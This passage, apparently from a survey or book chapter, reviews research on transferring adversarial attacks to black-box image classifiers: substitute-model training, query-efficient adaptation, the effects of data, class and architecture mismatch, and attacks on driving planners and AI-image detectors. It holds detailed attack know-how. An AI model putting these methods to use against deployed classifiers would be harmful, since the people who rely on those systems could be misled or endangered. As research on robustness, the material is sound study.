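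Sample images also did little against adversarially trained models. Two such versions of ResNet-50 predicted the attacker's target class 4.6% and 0.6% of the time.

### Models with no classes in common

An attacker may have neither photographs of the target class nor a surrogate model trained to recognise it. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have ...*, proposed finding a stand-in class. The attacker sends the victim model unaltered images from each source class and counts the labels it returns. The counts form a class correspondence matrix, whose entry for (lizard, snake) is the share of lizard images that the victim labels as snakes. To make the victim label an image as a snake, the attacker picks the source class with the highest share of images labelled as snakes and uses the surrogate to perturb the image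 towards that class.

The researchers divided ImageNet into broad classes and trained surrogates on fifteen of them and victims on another fifteen. One of the two attacks they tried raises the surrogate's score for the stand-in class, while the other changes the surrogate's intermediate features so that small auxiliary classifiers recognise the stand-in class in them. Both are per-image attacks, but the matrix could equally choose the target class for a generator.

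The feature method worked far better, which fits the idea that the surrogate's own class boundaries are irrelevant to a victim with different classes. At ε = 16, averaged over six victims, using small vehicles as a proxy for large vehicles succeeded 65.3% of the time, and using lizards for snakes succeeded 56.5% of the time. Using insects for beetles succeeded only 32.0% of the time and boats for large vehicles 2.1%, although the researchers had picked all of these pairs for their strong correspondence. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that strong correspondence is not sufficient for success, though they suspect it is necessary. Success also depended on the starting image: pictures of monkeys were classified as snakes 84% of the time, and pictures of clothing 32%.

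The matrix needs only labels, and its pattern stayed much the same when the researchers changed the victim's architecture, so one matrix can serve for several victims trained on the same data. An attacker might also guess many of the links, because they are intuitive. But the step isn't always small, and for victims that classify scenes, such as campsites and volcanoes, the researchers ran all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set through one such victim.

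Feedback during the attack added much more. In one of the harder pairs, monkeys standing in for mustelids (weasels and their relatives), the feature method alone succeeded 24% of the time. Starting a query-based search from its result raised the success rate to 61% after 500 queries and 81% after 1,000. The same search without that starting point reached 12% and 30%.

### Copying the victim

With more queries, an attacker can train a surrogate to imitate the victim, and so deal with the bias before training any attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using nothing but the victim's labels. Their procedure for a digit classifier runs as follows:

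1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send every new image to the victim and record its label.
3. Train the imitation, which they call a substitute, on the labelled images.
4. For each image x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(J(x)), where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the victim gave.
5. Return to step 2.

The gradient points in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the new images fall where the substitute is most likely to be wrong about the victim's boundaries. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

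When the researchers queried the victim with random noise, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the victim was built for. The method still worked when the images differed somewhat from the victim's training data. The victim was a classifier that an online service had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from a substitute whose training started with 150 MNIST test images. The rate was 78.72% when training started with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The trackpad substitute was much less accurate at classifying digits (67% against 81%), so a substitute can be useful to an attacker without being good at the task. The misclassification rates are for changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, many times the limits used on photographs.

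If the set doubles every round, the later rounds need most of the queries. Papernot and colleagues therefore double it for only the first σ rounds, then add a random sample of κ images per round. Starting with n images and running ρ rounds, this takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries instead of n · 2^ρ. With 100 starting images, three doubling rounds and three rounds that each add 400 images, the total is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

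Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, removed the starting images altogether. A generator G turns random numbers z into synthetic images, the victim T labels them, and the substitute D learns to match T. The two networks have opposing losses:

L_D = d(T(x̂), D(x̂))

L_G = exp(−d(T(x̂), D(x̂))) + 0.2 · CrossEntropy(D(G(z, n)), n)

Here x̂ is a synthetic image and d is the distance between the two outputs. The substitute is trained to reduce this distance, while the first term of L_G trains the generator to produce images that increase it. With that term alone, the generator could end up producing images from only a small region of the input space or a few classes, and the substitute would learn nothing about the rest. The second term therefore trains the generator to produce an image of a randomly chosen class n, and the generator has a separate branch for each class. The formula uses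 the substitute's class prediction because the attacker can't compute gradients through the victim.

On MNIST, a standard iterative attack on this substitute succeeded 96.4% of the time when the victim returned probabilities and 64.6% when it returned only labels. The same attack on a network trained with the victim's own training images succeeded 85.7% of the time. This supports the adaptation view, since feedback on synthetic images helped the attack more than the real data did, though only when the feedback included probabilities. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim freely, and Feng and colleagues object that the method needs a massive number of queries.

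### Carrying over part of the attack model

Training a substitute takes thousands of queries before the first attack. CG-Attack, the method of Feng and colleagues, instead keeps the attack model and uses queries to correct only a few of its parameters.

The attack model here is a distribution of perturbations that depends on the image. It turns random numbers into a perturbation η by

η = g(μ + σ ⊙ z₀; x, φ)

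where z₀ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, x is the image, and g is an invertible network with weights φ. To fit it on the surrogates, the researchers sample random perturbations inside the budget and score each one by exp(−λ · loss). The loss is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, or zero if it has no lead. Training makes the network's probabilities follow these scores, so that perturbations which fool the surrogates become likely draws.

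The attack keeps φ fixed against the victim and uses queries to adjust the mean μ and the spread σ separately for each image. Relearning φ would take far too many queries because the network is large, but keeping all three fixed would preserve the surrogate's biases. This approach assumes that similar values of φ work for two classifiers even when they require different values of μ and σ. The attack draws a batch of perturbations and sends the altered images to the victim. If none succeeds, it moves μ and σ towards the best perturbations and draws again.

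A toy example shows what the feedback does. Suppose an attacker is working on one bird photograph, and g takes only two numbers, z₁ for the strength of faint stripes and z₂ for the strength of faint spots. Stripes fooled the surrogate, so the fitted mean is (2, 0), with a spread of 1 in each direction. The victim is more sensitive to spots. Its lead for the correct species is 6 − z₁ − 2z₂, and the attack succeeds when the lead reaches zero. The attacker doesn't know this formula and sees only the lead after each query. In each round, the attacker tries four points, each one step from the mean, and moves the mean to the average of the two with the smallest leads.

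| Round | Mean | Points tried and lead that remains | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0): 3; (1, 0): 5; (2, 1): 2; (2, −1): 6 | (2.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5): 1.5; (1.5, 0.5): 3.5; (2.5, 1.5): 0.5; (2.5, −0.5): 4.5 | (3, 1) |

A random draw from the surrogate's original distribution would fool the victim 3.7% of the time, because z₁ + 2z₂ has mean 2 and variance 5 and must reach 6. The chance rises to 13% after one round of adaptation and 33% after two. An attacker who kept drawing from the original distribution would need about 27 queries on average, while one who adapts uses eight queries over the two rounds and then needs about three more.

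This kind of adaptation fails when the attack model cannot produce a change that would fool the victim. In the example, if only a change of colour could fool the victim, no choice of mean would help, because the attack model can produce only stripes and spots. Something similar may have happened to TREMBA, an earlier method that searches only among the outputs of a generator trained on a surrogate. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran it as a targeted attack on ImageNet classifiers with up to 10,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 91.1% of images against VGG-16 but only 13.3% against Inception-v3, where SignHunter, a search that uses no surrogate, succeeded every time.

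Feng and colleagues tested CG-Attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used surrogates whose training data differed from the victim's to varying degrees. The table gives success rates and mean queries per successful attack, averaged over four victims. MetaAttack, described below, also learns from surrogates.

| Surrogate's training data | CG-Attack | MetaAttack | SignHunter (no surrogate) |
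|---|---|---|---|
| Same images as the victim | 100%, 53 queries | 100%, 372 queries | 98%, 189 queries |
| Different images, same classes | 99%, 100 queries | 97%, 397 queries | 100%, 162 queries |
| Different classes | 99%, 121 queries | 94%, 387 queries | 99%, 149 queries |

CG-Attack keeps its success rate when the data differ, as the researchers emphasise, but SignHunter also nearly always succeeds with up to 10,000 queries per image, so it is more useful to compare the number of queries. CG-Attack needs 72% fewer than SignHunter when surrogate and victim share their data, 38% fewer when the images differ, and 19% fewer when the classes differ. SignHunter's figures change only because the researchers retrained the victims on half the data. CG-Attack's lead is clearer on typical images, with a median of 21 queries in the hardest case against 41 to 69.

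The results also depend on having good surrogates. Feng and colleagues used three for each victim. When Yin and colleagues tested CG-Attack with one, it averaged 233 queries on CIFAR-10, more than SignHunter's 183, even though the surrogate and victims shared their training data. Different implementations may explain some of this, since the two groups' figures for MetaAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-18 also differ about tenfold (335 and 3,303 queries) at the same perturbation budget.

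Feedback did not fully make up for a surrogate that differed from the victim, either. Against an ImageNet victim hardened by adversarial training, CG-Attack with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 63.3% of images and SignHunter on 60.1%. With a hardened surrogate, CG-Attack succeeded on 72.1%.

### Learning how to adapt

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For an attacker, each image is a task. MetaAttack (2020) trains a network to predict the gradient that an attacker would otherwise estimate with queries, and uses the prediction to guide changes to the image. In the table, its success rate fell more than CG-Attack's when the classes differed, and it always needed more queries than SignHunter, so predicted gradients may not transfer well.

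Yin and colleagues apply meta-learning to a generator of the same type as in CG-Attack. Training has an inner and an outer update. Starting from the shared weights θ, the inner update takes k steps of the training algorithm Adam, with learning rate α, to fool the surrogate on image i alone:

θᵢ = Adam(Lᵢ, θ, k, α)

After doing this separately for n images, the outer update moves the shared weights a little way towards the average of the results:

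θ ← θ + β · (1/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ)

If a weight starts at 1.0 and two images move it to 1.2 and 1.6, the average shift is 0.4. With β = 0.1, the shared weight becomes 1.04. The researchers used 16 images per batch and four inner steps. Over many batches, θ settles at a point from which four steps can adapt it to most new images.

The inner update needs gradients, which the victim doesn't provide, so the attacker first adjusts the surrogate's last three layers so that it reproduces the victim's scores on images from earlier attacks. The attacker then runs the inner update for the new image on this corrected surrogate and uses the resulting perturbation as the starting point for an ordinary query attack. Each attack produces more scores for correcting the surrogate.

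Combining the generator with Square Attack, which tries random coloured squares and keeps those that help, cut mean queries on CIFAR-10 from 249 to 44, or by 82%. When the surrogate had trained on CIFAR-10 and the victims on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, the generator cut mean queries from 154 to 75, or by about half. Success was at least 99.5% with or without the generator. As with CG-Attack, the reduction was smaller when the data differed, but it was still large.

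It is less clear that the saving comes from feedback. The researchers measured how often the very first query succeeded against two ImageNet classifiers:

| Generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without meta-learning | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Meta-trained, surrogate left as it was | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| Meta-trained, surrogate corrected with the victim's scores | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Meta-training, which doesn't involve the victim, added more than 22 points. Using the victim's scores added 2.2 and 0.9 points. The surrogate and victims had learned from the same images in this test, so the scores had little bias to correct. They might help more against a victim trained on different data, but the published ablation doesn't cover that case. As it stands, the ablation supports the rival view that much of a good attack can be learned in advance.

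Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, carry over even less of the surrogate. They leave the perturbations to random search and learn only a rule for adjusting the search. At step t, Square Attack holds a perturbation ξᵗ and draws a change δ. It keeps whichever version gives the victim the higher loss:

ξᵗ⁺¹ = the better of ξᵗ and Π(ξᵗ + δ), with δ drawn from D_ω(t, history)

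Π clips the result back into the budget. The distribution D_ω sets the size and colour of the next square. In the original attack, a hand-made schedule fixes the sizes and all colours are equally likely. Here two tiny networks with weights ω choose them, and their only inputs are the step number and how often recent squares helped. This search is the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts ω to maximise

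E[L(f, x, y, ξ)]

the victim's expected loss over classifiers f, labelled images (x, y) and the randomness of the search. Following gradients back through a thousand steps would be hopelessly noisy, so in practice the researchers train each step to raise the loss immediately.

Neither network receives the image or the classes as input, so new images or classes don't give them unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained them on a single CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,000 images, then used them unchanged elsewhere. One CIFAR-100 classifier still classified 37.8% of images correctly after 500 queries, compared with 41.3% for the better of two hand-made schedules. In a targeted attack using 2,500 queries on an ordinary ImageNet VGG-16, the share of images on which the attack failed fell from 51.5% to 16.5%.

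The learned rule's advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Over 16 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, it lowered accuracy by a further 4.3 points on average at 500 queries and by 0.4 at 5,000. With enough queries, random search finds most of the adversarial examples that can be found, so learning from surrogates helps mainly when queries are scarce.

### What the queries cost

Services often charge for queries or limit their rate, and most of these attacks need class scores, which a service can withhold. At CG-Attack's average of 121 queries per image, attacking 1,000 images takes about 121,000 queries. Building a substitute takes 6,400 queries, after which attacks need no more, so it would use fewer queries in total after about 53 images. However, the two figures come from different datasets, and the substitute fails more often.

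In tests on a commercial image-tagging service, with a tight limit of 500 queries per image, CG-Attack removed the service's top three labels from 17 of 20 photographs, and the best competing method did so from 14. The sample is too small to separate them. Yin and colleagues used 100 photographs, and their generator raised SignHunter's success rate from 51% to 82%. Nobody outside the company knew what data the service had been trained on, but the test photographs came from ImageNet, as did the surrogates' training data, so the inputs at least were similar to those the attack model had learned from.

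The system's owner may also notice the repeated queries used to adapt an attack. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that a service refuse to answer a run of inputs that all lie within ε of one another, which they say would make most such attacks ineffective, including their own. The clean photographs used to build a class correspondence matrix would pass this check. So would any attack that succeeds on the first query, as the meta-trained generator did on 60% of images against ResNet-18. But almost all of those successes came from what the generator had learned before it queried the victim, so the check would remove most of the benefit of adaptation while preserving most of what advance training provides.

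Recent work such as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* still combines loosely matched source data with queries. Query limits constrain outsiders, but a company testing its own classifier can switch off the detector and send as many queries as its hardware allows. It can also compute gradients directly instead of using a surrogate.

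## The view that mismatch makes attacks unreliable

An outside attacker who can't query the victim model can't correct a poor surrogate, and may not know that it is poor. Sceptics argue that published success rates hide this problem, because researchers usually train the surrogate and the victim on the same images and classes. In the 2026 benchmark, for instance, the generators that fooled convolutional networks more than 95% of the time were trained against one ImageNet classifier and tested on others.

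Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, questioned whether an attacker would ever know nothing about a victim's model but have its exact training data. Companies often publish the kinds of model they use but rarely share their labelled data, so a real attacker should know less about the data than about the architecture. Their main example is a hospital that uses a network to grade patients' pain from their faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the network but couldn't send it test photographs. Medicine also has many ways of classifying pain, so the patient wouldn't know which labels the network uses. Malware authors have a similar problem, because antivirus products sort malware into very different sets of families.

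Richards and colleagues tested whether attack success falls steadily as the overlap shrinks. If it did, none of this would matter much, because an attacker could lower the expected success rate to match.

### Varying the overlap

Reducing the overlap between two training sets can also change their size. To avoid that, the researchers trained every model on half of a dataset. The surrogate and victim got different halves at 0% overlap and the same half at 100%. To vary class overlap, they likewise trained each CIFAR-100 model on 50 of the 100 classes, so a surrogate and a victim could share anywhere from very few classes to all 50.

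They gave the surrogate the victim's architecture, which favours the attacker, and ran a per-image attack of up to 1,000 steps with a large perturbation budget (ε = 0.3). They measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes. On CIFAR-100, they tested all 25 combinations of five levels of class overlap and five levels of data overlap, training two new networks for each, and repeated the whole set five times.

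The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A value of 1 would mean success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative value means success tends to fall as overlap rises.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

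Both correlations change sign between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain very similar small photographs. The pattern wasn't always linear either. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of somewhat larger photographs, success rose to 35 points when the models shared half their classes and three quarters of their data, higher than at any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain these results.

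Some of these correlations are weak evidence. With 25 combinations, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.4 about one time in twenty, so the −0.31 on CIFAR-100 could reflect no relationship, and the 0.22 on Mini-ImageNet probably could too. The researchers argue that the variation between runs is too small to explain why fewer shared classes helped on CIFAR-100. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 are much stronger evidence that having more of the victim's images helped on both datasets with 100 classes, as common sense would suggest. The results therefore support the sceptics more on shared classes than on shared data.

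The design also leaves out much of the mismatch an attacker would face. Two random halves of CIFAR-100 share no images but come from the same distribution, unlike a dataset that an attacker builds from other cameras, websites or hospitals.

### One chance to attack

On both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attack success varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes. In a finer-grained test on a subset of ImageNet, it varied widely whenever the models shared 25 classes or fewer.

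Richards and colleagues assume that the attacker needs some minimum success rate and has one chance to reach it, because a failed attack alerts the defender. A good average can mislead such an attacker. Suppose the attack has to lower the victim's accuracy by at least 30 points. One surrogate gives an average drop of 35 points with a standard deviation of 3, and another gives an average drop of 40 with a standard deviation of 15. If the results follow a bell curve, the first attack reaches its goal 95% of the time and the second only 75%. The attacker should choose the surrogate with the lower average, but can only know this by measuring the spread, which means training many pairs of models.

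Some of the extra variation comes from averaging over few classes. Some classes are easier to attack than others, and the researchers chose the shared classes at random. If success rates differ between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over two classes has a standard deviation of about 14 points, while an average over 50 has one of about 3. A real attacker who shares only two classes with the victim would face this variation too, because they can't choose easy ones.

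### Hiding classes from the attack

Their remedy makes the attack depend less on any one of the surrogate's classes. Suppose a surrogate gives a photograph of a beagle scores of 6 for beagle, 5 for basset hound, 1 for tabby cat and 0 for truck. An ordinary attack raises the scores of the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, so about 98% of the increase goes to basset hound. If the victim has no basset hound class, most of that increase may be wasted.

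The masked attack multiplies the surrogate's scores by a random mask M, which hides some of the classes, before computing each step:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(M ⊙ f(x + δ), y))

Here δ is the perturbation, α the step size, f(x + δ) the surrogate's scores for the altered image, y the correct class and ℓ the loss. When the mask hides basset hound, the step pushes the image toward cat and truck instead. The attack repeats this with 100 masks at each step, clips each result to the budget and averages the results. The averaged perturbation should depend less on which of the surrogate's classes the victim has.

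On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masking almost removed the effect of the number of shared classes on attack success, which instead rose with the amount of shared data. Richards and colleagues therefore suggest a way to estimate the worst case. An attacker or defender trains two models that share few classes and no images, runs the masked attack from one to the other, and treats the result as a lower bound on success against the real victim. They estimate that testing every combination would take at least 20 times the resources.

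This bound has been observed but not proved, and it holds only if the real victim matches the surrogate at least as well as the stand-in does. The stand-in shares the surrogate's architecture and draws its images from the same collection, so results on a victim with a different architecture or image source could fall below the bound. The evidence on full ImageNet is also thin. It consists of single runs with up to 100 shared classes, because a full study would have taken an estimated 40,000 GPU hours. The experiments also tested only per-image attacks. A generator's training loss could include the same masks, but it is not known whether that would make its results more consistent.

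### Eight kinds of mismatch

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, came to the problem while trying to test the classifiers of large technology companies. They needed a surrogate but did not know the victims' dataset sources, model architecture or class balance, the three unknowns that DUMB stands for.

They set up three two-way classification tasks: bikes against motorbikes, cats against dogs, and men against women. For each, they collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 images per dataset. They then trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each dataset at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 models per task. Every model served as both a surrogate and a victim, so each task had 576 pairs. They ran 12,960 tests in total, using seven optimised attacks and six simple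 edits such as blurring.

| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance | Pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 24 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 72 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 48 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 144 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 24 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 72 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 48 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 144 |

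In C1 the surrogate is the victim, so the attacker has full access to it. Only 4% of the pairs fall into this case, and outside a laboratory an attacker without such access can't tell which of the other seven cases applies.

A change of architecture reduced the attacks' success the most. All the attacks did better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures matched, and nearly failed in the other four cases. The best was TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven designed for transfer. On the men-and-women task, it fooled the victim nearly every time in four of the eight cases. The simple edits, which use no surrogate, beat the optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. The most effective edit was a conspicuous black square over part of the picture.

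This may not be a general law about architecture, for two reasons. First, most of the seven attacks are old and transfer poorly, whereas trained generators in the 2026 benchmark transferred easily between convolutional networks. Second, the researchers fine-tuned existing networks, so two models with the same architecture probably started from the same pretrained weights. The benefit of matching architectures may therefore come partly from shared learned features. That would fit the 2019 chest X-ray test, in which a matching architecture helped little because the two networks had learned from different data.

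Class balance affected attack success in a way that an overall success rate doesn't show. When the victim had been trained on 875 pictures of men and 3,500 of women, TI-FGSM could make it label a man as a woman whatever the surrogate's class balance, but making it label a woman as a man was extremely hard. Alecci and colleagues point out that malware and hate speech are also usually the rarer class in their datasets, and attackers want to disguise them as the common class, which is the easier direction. This is bad news for defenders, although the study mostly found attacks to be fragile.

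The effect of the image source is harder to judge. C5 and C6 were among the better cases for the attacker, so switching search engines seems to have weakened attacks less than switching architectures. But two search engines can return the same photograph, and the researchers removed duplicates only within each dataset, so the two datasets may share images. A separate analysis compared attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. On the men-and-women task, the attacks did better against the Google models, which were also less accurate to begin with. This shows that direction matters, but not how much the attacker loses by using a different source.

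Less accurate victim models were easier to fool. The attacks transferred poorly when the task was to distinguish bikes from motorbikes, which the models did almost perfectly, and well when it was to distinguish men from women, where accuracy was lower. No architecture was clearly the best surrogate, which contradicts earlier advice that attackers should prefer simple ones. These results give little guidance to an attacker choosing a surrogate for an unknown victim.

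### Transfer that fell but stayed high

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the group that introduced the class correspondence matrix, tested a harder change of data. It built two datasets, A and B, from different parts of ImageNet. Each had 15 broad classes, ten of which appeared in both. The datasets had no images in common, and even the shared classes had different contents. "Bird" meant jays, magpies and three other species in A, and robins, chickadees and three others in B.

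The attack was targeted and worked on several of the surrogate's layers at once. At each layer ℓ, a small auxiliary classifier estimates the probability that the features belong to the target class t. The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

Σ_ℓ λ_ℓ [p(t | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖] − γ · CrossEntropy(f(x + δ), t)

The first term makes the features at every chosen layer resemble those of the target class, the second moves them away from those of the original image, and the third makes the surrogate's final answer the target class. The weights λ, η and γ balance the terms. The baseline was TMIM, a standard attack that uses only the final answer.

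The surrogate was always a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121, so the architectures differed throughout. At ε = 16, the targeted success rates were:

| Victim trained on | Attack | Surrogate trained on the same dataset | Surrogate trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TMIM | 19.2% | 11.4% |
| A | Five layers plus final answer | 77.8% | 56.2% |
| B | TMIM | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| B | Five layers plus final answer | 78.5% | 63.1% |

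The stronger attack lost 15 to 22 points when the data changed, but it still performed far better than TMIM with matching data. Against these victims, the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of training images. This is good evidence against the claim that mismatch defeats attacks in general. It also casts doubt on how far the DUMB results extend to newer methods, since the stronger attack transferred across architectures and datasets at once.

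Even here, the effect of the mismatch depended on the measure of success. TMIM's targeted success fell by nearly half when the data changed, but its untargeted success, the share of images that the victim got wrong in any way, rose from 33.5% to 37.8% on B and from 29.9% to 34.8% on A. Richards and colleagues also sometimes found more untargeted success with less overlap.

The best version of the attack also changed with the kind of mismatch. When the surrogate had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim only the 15 in B, including the surrogate's final answer lowered targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two models' decision boundaries were too different for the final answer to be useful. When a surrogate with 15 classes instead attacked a victim with 1,000, the best targeted success was below 13%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's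 classes can't tell which version to use or what success rate to expect.

### Why some mismatch can help

The results in which less overlap helps would be less puzzling if mismatch affected a surrogate in more than one way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that trained the bird generator, offer an explanation of this kind in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* They start from the known finding that attacks transfer better when the surrogate has been hardened by training on slightly perturbed adversarial examples, but worse when the training perturbations are large.

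Their explanation uses two quantities. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the loss gradients of the surrogate F and the victim G for the same image:

S = cos(∇ℓ_F, ∇ℓ_G)

Gradient similarity is 1 when the image change that most increases the surrogate's loss also most increases the victim's, and 0 when the two directions are unrelated. Smoothness is how slowly the surrogate's own gradient changes as the image changes. It is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and a smaller value means a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, a direction that works at the original image keeps working across the whole perturbation budget.

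They derive a lower bound on the chance that an attack transfers. Smoother surrogates raise it, and its dependence on similarity has the form

C − k · √(1 − S)

where C and k are positive and S is the lowest similarity over the data. Suppose C is 0.9 and k is 0.8. The bound is 0.90 at a similarity of 1, 0.65 at 0.9 and 0.33 at 0.5. The first small loss of similarity costs the most. This is only a guarantee, and the actual success rate can be well above it.

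Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but less similar to the victim. Small training perturbations increase smoothness a lot and reduce similarity only a little, so transfer improves. With larger perturbations, smoothness increases little further while similarity keeps falling. The researchers attribute the loss of similarity to distribution shift, since the surrogate learns from images that differ from those used to train the victim.

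To test this more broadly, they changed the surrogate's training data in four other ways. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, cutmix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, cutout blanks out part of an image, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain. All four lowered gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, and the three that alter labels lowered it most. The table shows untargeted attack success rates against a ResNet-50 victim trained normally on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8.

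| Surrogate's training | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 57.1% | 31.3% |
| Cutmix | 46.4% | 19.5% |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 50.7% |

An ordinary surrogate reached 79.9%. Changes that many developers routinely make to improve accuracy caused large losses, even though the surrogate still learned from the victim's own dataset. This supports the sceptics' claim that small differences in training can matter a great deal. However, the shifts are artificial, and separate collections of photographs may differ in other ways.

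The same analysis led to a better surrogate. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains towards weights whose neighbours also perform well, raised the success rate to 97.5% without changing the data. Adding a penalty on the sensitivity of the surrogate's scores to each pixel raised it to 98.6%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the combination raised success against MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 73.1%. But the ranking of the individual methods depended on the dataset. Sharpness-aware minimisation beat a penalty on the loss gradient in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 and lost in 11 of 12 on ImageNette.

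This account may also help to explain a strange finding from Richards and colleagues. When they hardened both the surrogate and the victim, the hardened victims did up to 5.9 points worse under attack than ordinary ones, and the gap grew as the models shared fewer classes. They attribute this to the defender's adversarial training overfitting to attacks that the defender's own classes can produce. But they also hardened the surrogates, and the 2023 results show that this alone can make an attack transfer better. Hardening only one of the two models would separate the explanations.

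### Driving planners and image detectors

Studies from 2026 found mixed results on how well attacks carry over to newer kinds of system. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four driving planners, which take camera images and choose a car's path from a fixed set of candidates. With full access to each planner, they raised the share of simulated scenes with an at-fault collision from 1–11% to 26–51%. An earlier attack designed for robot arms reached only 8–31% with the same budget and optimiser.

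The difference came from the objective each attack maximised. On two recorded drives, the new attack's gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 and 0.50 with a gradient that leads to collisions. The older attack's similarity was close to zero on both drives because it maximised the planner's training loss, which had almost nothing to do with crashes. An attack can therefore fail in a new application because its objective no longer suits the task, even when the attacker can see everything inside the target system.

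The researchers also trained a single patch to work across many scenes, and digitally pasted it onto nearby vehicles in the camera images. On one recorded drive, it raised the collision rate of the planner DiffusionDrive from 16.7% to 33.3%. The rates on that drive change in steps of 8.3 percentage points, which suggests about twelve scenes, so the trained patch probably added two collisions and a random patch added one. Over a much larger set of drives, the trained patch raised the rate from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive but only from 9.3% to 10.7% for another planner. Bouzidi and colleagues describe transfer between planners of the same family as partial, so the results with full access are weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

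Detectors of AI-generated images look much more vulnerable. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested three types of detector, each trained separately on images from four generators. In almost all cases, an attack computed on a detector trained on one generator's images also fooled detectors of the same type trained on another's. When both the type of detector and the training images differed, the target detectors' average accuracy after the attack was between 49% and 52%.

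Half of the test images were real and half generated, so this accuracy is no better than guessing. A detector that gives every image the same answer would also score 50%, and one of the three types may have done this, since it averaged 50.00% with no measurable spread. If its answer was always "generated", the detector would be useless to its owner, but the attacker would still have failed to pass any fakes off as real. All three types also rely on the same kind of signal, which Jiang and colleagues say is why the attack transferred so widely, so the result may not extend to detectors that work differently.

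Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, used a more varied set of four detectors and five image generators. When they used a trained network to attack the same detector it was trained against, with images from the same generator, the detectors still caught an average of only 0.71% of the fakes. Two per-image attacks did about as well, with detection rates of 1.56% and 0.35%, although one of them left one detector catching 17.6% of the fakes from one generator.

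Attacks transferred unevenly between detectors, often working better in one direction than in the other. Transfer also depended on which generator had produced the images. Awad and colleagues recommend varying the detector and the source of the images separately, because a success rate measured on one generator's images may not hold for another's.

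## Does a measured gap between distributions predict success?

An attacker with only one chance, or a tester on a tight budget, would like to know in advance whether an attack model trained on ImageNet will work on bird photographs. They could collect some of these photographs, measure how much they differ from ImageNet's, and expect more success when the difference is small. Researchers who study ordinary classifiers have long worked on a similar problem, because a spam filter trained on one person's email may fail on another's. Much of what they found also applies to attacks.

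### Four discrepancy measures

In the earlier garden-feeder example, the source data (P) is half sparrows and half owls, and the target data (Q) is 90% owls. The attack's fooling rate was 60% on P and 36% on Q. We assume that P and Q differ only in their mix of species.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs A:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

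The set of owls gives the largest difference here, so TV is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The inputs on which an attack works also form a set, so the success rate of a fixed attack on a fixed model can't change by more than TV. Here it fell by 0.24.

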